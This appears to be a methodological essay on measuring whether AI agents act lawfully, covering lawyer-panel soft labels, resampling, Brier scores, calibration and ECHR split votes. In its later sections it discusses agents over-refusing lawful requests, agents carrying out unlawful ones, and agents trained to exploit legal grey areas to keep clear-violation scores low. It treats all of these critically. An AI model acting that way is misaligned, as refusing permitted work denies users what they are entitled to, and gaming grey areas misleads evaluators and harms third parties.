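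The source of the labels can matter even more. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared image classifiers trained on synthetic labels with others trained on human labels. On images that people disagreed about, the synthetic-label classifiers scored about 28% higher when the test labels were also synthetic. When people relabelled the test images, those classifiers' accuracy fell by 23–32%, while the human-label classifiers' accuracy rose by 5–11%. A designer who uses a language model to label the actions of language models risks inflating scores in the same way.

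Contested items also make it hard to tell good performers from bad ones. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare an expert with a coin toss. If experts split three to two, another expert from the same profession will match the majority only 60% of the time, and a coin will match it 50% of the time. They checked this on chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority on 95% of findings where the five nearly all agreed, but on 63% where the five had split three to two.

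A single score across all items can hide a model's weakness. When five radiologists agreed on whether an X-ray showed a medical device, three other radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98, and leading AI models scored more than 22 points lower. When the five split, the models scored slightly higher than the other three. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. In a test of lawfulness, most of the evidence about whether an agent respects the law therefore comes from the clear items.

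### Resampling the items and the lawyers

The margin of 5 points accounts for the choice of items but not the choice of lawyers. Resampling can account for both. A computer draws 200 items at random from the 200 in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the violation rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results is the sampling error. To account for the panel as well, the computer also draws five lawyers with replacement from the original five in each repetition.

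Resampling to estimate the margin of error should draw whole lawyers, not separate votes for each item, because a strict lawyer is strict throughout the test. Suppose the agent's violation rate would be 13, 16, 19, 22 or 25%, depending on which of the five lawyers labelled the test alone. Redrawing whole lawyers moves the panel's 19% by about 4 points either way. Redrawing votes item by item moves it by only about 1 point, because the differences between lawyers average out over the items. Redrawing both items and whole lawyers gives a margin of about 6 points, compared with 4.6 for items alone.

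Items that depend on the same legal question should also stay together in each draw. To compare two agents, the computer uses the same items and lawyers for both in each draw and counts how often each agent does better. Five lawyers are too few for a precise answer, and resampling can't show how kinds of lawyers missing from the panel would have voted.

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) developed a related method for dermatology. Their classifiers used three photographs to choose among 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought likely, and earlier researchers had merged each set of rankings into one top condition and treated it as the truth. Stutz and his colleagues instead used the rankings as evidence of how plausible each condition was. They drew 1,000 sets of plausibilities consistent with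 that evidence, noted the top condition in each, and scored the classifier against all of these conditions.

A case's "annotation certainty" is the share of draws in which the same condition comes top. It was well below 100% for at least a quarter of the cases. A classifier's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, and the old single-label method usually overstated accuracy. The results also depended on how much the researchers trusted the dermatologists. The researchers couldn't determine the right level of trust from the data, so they reported results for a range of levels.

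The same calculation works for a panel of five lawyers if we start by assuming that every split of opinion in the profession is equally likely. The panel's majority then has a 98% chance of matching the profession's majority after a unanimous vote, 89% after a four-to-one vote and 66% after a three-to-two vote.

Stutz and colleagues separate two kinds of doubt. For legal labels, these correspond roughly to having too few or careless labellers and having a question with no clear answer. Annotation certainty mainly measures the first kind. If 1,000 lawyers split 600 to 400, annotation certainty is practically 100%, because it is clear which side has the majority, even though the lawyers still disagree. To account for the second kind, the researchers also checked whether a classifier's top two or three conditions matched the doctors'. Scores fell sharply, and the ranking of the classifiers changed.

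### Scoring probabilities

A test can also ask an agent how likely an action is to be unlawful. The Brier score, which Stiglitz used for Supreme Court votes, measures how good the answers are:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the agent's probability for item i, yᵢ is the label and n is the number of items. The label is usually 0 or 1, but Leznik (2026) points out in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* that it can be any number in between, so the formula also works with soft labels.

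If three of five lawyers call an action unlawful, its soft label is 0.6. Against that label, an agent that answers 60% has a squared error of 0, and one that answers 100% has an error of 0.16. Against the majority label of 1, the errors are reversed. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses the same 60–40 split to argue that scoring against single labels penalises honest uncertainty.

Small panels do less damage here than one might expect. If a share s of the profession would call the action unlawful and n lawyers vote, the expected squared gap is

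(p − s)² + s(1 − s)/n

The second term depends on which lawyers happen to be chosen and is the same for every agent, so on average it doesn't affect how agents rank. Given enough items, even one randomly chosen lawyer per item would rank them correctly. The absolute difference between p and the panel's share can favour a less accurate agent, even on average. If 70% of the profession would answer "unlawful", an agent that answers 70% will differ from a panel of five by an average of 17 percentage points, and one that wrongly answers 80% will differ by slightly less.

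### Calibration when people disagree

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, groups a model's answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that this measure goes wrong if "correct" means "matches the majority".

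If 70% of lawyers would call each of 100 actions unlawful, a perfect forecaster of legal opinion answers 70% every time. The majority label is always "unlawful", so the forecaster is scored as right all 100 times with only 70% confidence, which gives it a calibration error of 30 points. It could remove the error only by answering 100%, even though 30% of lawyers would not call the actions unlawful.

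Baan and his co-authors showed this with sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence followed from the other. A forecaster given the exact split of the votes had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. They applied temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all of a model's answers more or less confident by one fixed factor. It cut the model's calibration error to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. They recommend reporting that distance, which they call DistCE. With two possible answers, it is the gap between the model's probability for an answer and the share of people who chose it.

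The sentence pairs came from a pool chosen because people had nearly disagreed about them, so they make the problem look larger than it would be in most tests. In the 200-action test, where 160 labels are unanimous, a forecaster that reproduced the panel's votes exactly would have a calibration error of 6.6 points.

Later work suggests that fitting a model to majority labels can make it worse. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset with one group of points whose true split was 70–30. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the error against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the error against labels drawn from the true split from 6.3% to 9.6%. On four datasets of images and sentences, correcting the models with the full spread of opinion reduced the error against that spread by 55–87%. For temperature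 scaling, one randomly drawn opinion per item worked as well as the full spread.

Leznik keeps the usual measure but replaces the share of correct answers in each group with the average soft label:

SMECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in group b, p̄_b is their average forecast and ȳ_b is their average soft label. A forecaster that matches every soft label scores 0. In Leznik's simulation, the ordinary measure gave such a forecaster an error of about 0.115, whether there were 500 items or 10,000. The error came from converting every probability to a yes-or-no label at a 50% cutoff, as a majority vote does. Leznik also objects to checking forecasts against individual yes-or-no outcomes, but this objection is weaker because he accepts that the resulting error disappears as outcomes accumulate.

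These measures suit labels that report professional opinion or forecast judges' votes better than labels about the correct answer. An agent that finds a binding decision most of the panel missed may be rightly 95% sure of an answer that three of the five lawyers reject, and DistCE would count its confidence as an error. The test can avoid this by asking the agent the same two questions as the labellers: how likely the action is to be unlawful, and how many of 100 judges would find it unlawful.

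### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Xu and colleagues applied these ideas to judges in their split-vote study. They extracted the votes from about 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Counting each article of the Convention separately gave 17,604 decisions, of which only about 7% were split. In the seven-judge Chambers, around 60% of the split votes were six to one.

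Disagreement was higher when the case was against a country with a strong democratic record. It also seemed higher when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group, but that result is doubtful because the published test statistic (−1.89) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.006 printed beside it. Disagreement was slightly lower in cases the court had selected as legally important. The legal expert attributed this to the court selecting cases after they are decided and preferring those on which the judges agreed.

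The researchers then trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict violations from the facts of a case and the articles the applicant relied on. The table compares its performance on unanimous and split decisions. The gap is the average distance between the model's probability and the judges' votes.

| | Unanimous | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the test | 1,463 | 112 |
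| F1 score | 69 | 54 |
| Gap | 25 points | 41 points |
| Gap after temperature scaling | 37 points | 28 points |
| Gap after training on the judges' vote shares | 25 points | 41 points |

A gap of 41 points on the split decisions is very poor. Answering 50% every time would give a gap of at most 36 points, since the most lopsided split vote in a Chamber, six to one, is 86% for one side. Temperature scaling narrowed the gap on split decisions mainly by pushing all the probabilities towards 50%, which widened it on unanimous ones. Over the whole test, it reduced the ordinary calibration error from 24 points to 3, while the gap from the judges' votes grew from 26 points to 37. A researcher who looked only at the ordinary measure would have seen a large improvement and missed the wider gap.

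Split decisions were harder for the model than unanimous ones. But among split decisions, a case's difficulty for the model was almost unrelated to how closely the judges had divided (a correlation of −0.07).

These results don't show how well current agents recognise contested cases, because they cover only 112 split decisions and come from a model far weaker than today's. Judges' recorded votes also understate how often they disagree. The comparison is easy to repeat with a current agent and needs no panel, because the court publishes its votes.

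### Proceed, ask or refuse

O'Keefe et al. (2025) want agents to be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. An agent that carries out a clearly unlawful request goes beyond that limit, and one that refuses a clearly lawful request fails to be loyal. When it is contested whether a request is lawful, neither carrying it out nor refusing is plainly wrong, and the agent can also ask.

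An agent can decide whether to proceed, refuse or ask by comparing the expected loss from each. Let p be the chance that the action is unlawful, L the loss from taking an unlawful action, R the loss from refusing a lawful one, and A the loss from asking someone who can settle the matter. The expected loss is p × L for proceeding, (1 − p) × R for refusing, and A for asking. If L is 10, R is 2 and A is 0.5, the agent should proceed when p is below 5%, refuse when it is above 75%, and ask in between. If L is only 1, as it might be for downloading one public page, the agent should proceed until p reaches 50%.

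Two restrictions distinguish this calculation from the similar-sounding "AI henchman", which treats illegality as one drawback among others. First, L must include the harm to other people and to the law itself, not just the penalty the user can expect. Second, the calculation applies only to contested actions, so no benefit to the user can justify a clearly unlawful one.

Whom the agent asks also matters. A user can say whether he holds a licence for a photograph, but his permission doesn't determine what copyright law allows. The agent needs to ask a lawyer about that, which costs more and takes longer.

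Researchers have built systems that decline to answer when people disagree. In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained one model to label text and another to estimate how a crowd would divide over it. The system answers only if the two models' predictions are close. It did better than methods that rely on the model's own confidence at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and about as well at detecting hate speech. The predictions are also close when both models predict an even split, so the researchers tried adding a penalty for indecision. An agent that used this method for legal questions would need the same penalty, or it would proceed even when it predicted that lawyers were evenly divided.

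Scoring should therefore count violations and over-refusals separately, as Imperial and colleagues did when they found that some agents also refused permitted scraping. Some tests count only violations. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a forum post, describes tests of eighteen models in scenarios based on the EU's AI Act and data protection law. Compliance rates ranged from 14% to 56%, but success meant refusing the illegal act, so an agent that refused every request would score 100%.

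Adding lawful requests doesn't solve the problem if everything is still combined into one score. Two agents each receive 60 clearly unlawful requests, 100 clearly lawful ones and 40 contested ones.

| | Cautious agent | Willing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unlawful requests carried out | 6 (10%) | 9 (15%) |
| Clearly lawful requests refused | 30 (30%) | 4 (4%) |
| Contested requests: proceeded, asked, refused | 2, 3, 35 | 12, 22, 6 |

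On the 160 clear requests, the cautious agent responds correctly 78% of the time and the willing agent 92%. If 150 of the requests had been unlawful and ten lawful, and each agent had kept the same accuracy on each type, the cautious agent would have scored 89% and the willing agent 86%. The designer's choice of mixture therefore affects the combined score but not the separate rates for lawful and unlawful requests.

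The last row has no right answers, but it shows how the agents handle doubtful requests. The cautious agent treats nearly all of them as forbidden, and the willing agent usually asks. A user or regulator can decide which is preferable for a given job.

### Does "contested" excuse bad conduct?

Critics can fairly object that a "contested" category lets developers hide violations. A company whose agent has done something embarrassing can nearly always find a lawyer to defend what the agent did. If the company persuades the designer to reclassify 10 of the 20 clear violations as contested, the clear violation rate falls from 10% to 5%.

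But the upper end of the range would stay at 30% no matter how many clear violations the developer reclassified as contested, because it counts every contested action as a violation. If the designer always publishes both ends, readers can see this manoeuvre. To lower the upper end, the developer would have to argue that some contested actions were clearly lawful, which is harder when part of the panel has called them unlawful.

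Evaluators need to set the rule for what counts as contested before the test. In the 200-action example, a single dissenter made an action contested. If four votes out of five were enough to make an action clear, the contested actions would fall from 40 to 26 and the range would narrow from 10–30% to 12–25%. Either rule is defensible, but someone who had already seen the results could choose the more convenient one.

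If the test allows only a few actions, such as choosing one of several photographs, the panel of lawyers can label them all in advance. Agents with more freedom will do things nobody foresaw, so the lawyers will have to label some actions afterwards. The designer can still choose the panel, the question and the voting rule before the test, and remove the agent's name from the records the lawyers read.

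The lawyers should also be independent of the developer. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how sellers of legal AI tools can bias a test by choosing easy tasks or reporting only averages. One company announced accuracy of more than 94% on a task so easy that programs that only count words do it almost perfectly. But no other group is an obvious replacement for the sellers. Academics have fewer conflicts of interest but lack money and often can't access the products, and public bodies have the right mandate but little technical expertise. An independent panel paid from a common fund would remove one conflict of interest, but the fund's manager would still choose the lawyers.

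Part of the objection still holds despite these replies. A developer could train an agent to avoid clear violations while exploiting every legal grey area, and the agent would have a very low clear violation rate. The number of contested actions is therefore worth reporting separately. In the earlier comparison, the first agent took 40 contested actions and the second took 12 on the same items. If the second agent finished those jobs in a clearly lawful way, the first could have done so too, and uncertainty about the law is a weak justification for taking the riskier route.

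### A reporting template

The table lists what a report on such a test should contain, with entries for the 200-action example. The legal details are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Target meaning | What competent lawyers agree on. "Unlawful" includes civil wrongs but not breach of contract |
| Jurisdiction | California law, and federal law as the Ninth Circuit applies it |
| Date | Law in force on 1 November 2026 |
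| Panel | Five practising lawyers, chosen at random from volunteers in the field, paid by the evaluator and not told which agent they were judging |
| Disagreement | 160 actions unanimous, 14 split four to one, 26 split three to two. Two lawyers disagree on 10.6% of actions (kappa 0.66) |
| Range | 10% clear violations, 30% if all contested actions count, 19% weighted by votes (plus or minus 6 points). Over-refusals reported separately |
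| Relabelling policy | Yearly review. Old labels stay available, and all agents are rescored together |

Guha and colleagues point out that the right answer to a question about eviction may differ even between counties. If a test covers several places or fields of law, the designer should give the range for each, because an acceptable average can hide a very poor result in one of them.

Lionetti and colleagues urge the creators of medical benchmarks to publish every annotator's answers, or at least the share who gave each answer, and to report both kinds of score with a comment on any change in ranking. The same advice suits legal tests, but developers may train on the items and answers once they are public. To reduce this risk, a designer can publish each lawyer's votes under an item number, release a few full items as samples and keep the rest private.

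The relabelling policy is necessary because courts sometimes settle contested questions. If a court later holds that ten of the 40 contested actions were unlawful, the agent's range narrows from 10–30% to 15–30%. If it holds that they were lawful, the range narrows to 10–25%. As with individual labels, the designer should publish the new range beside the old one. She should also set a date in advance for reviewing the labels, so that nobody can call for a review only when a new ruling favours a particular agent.
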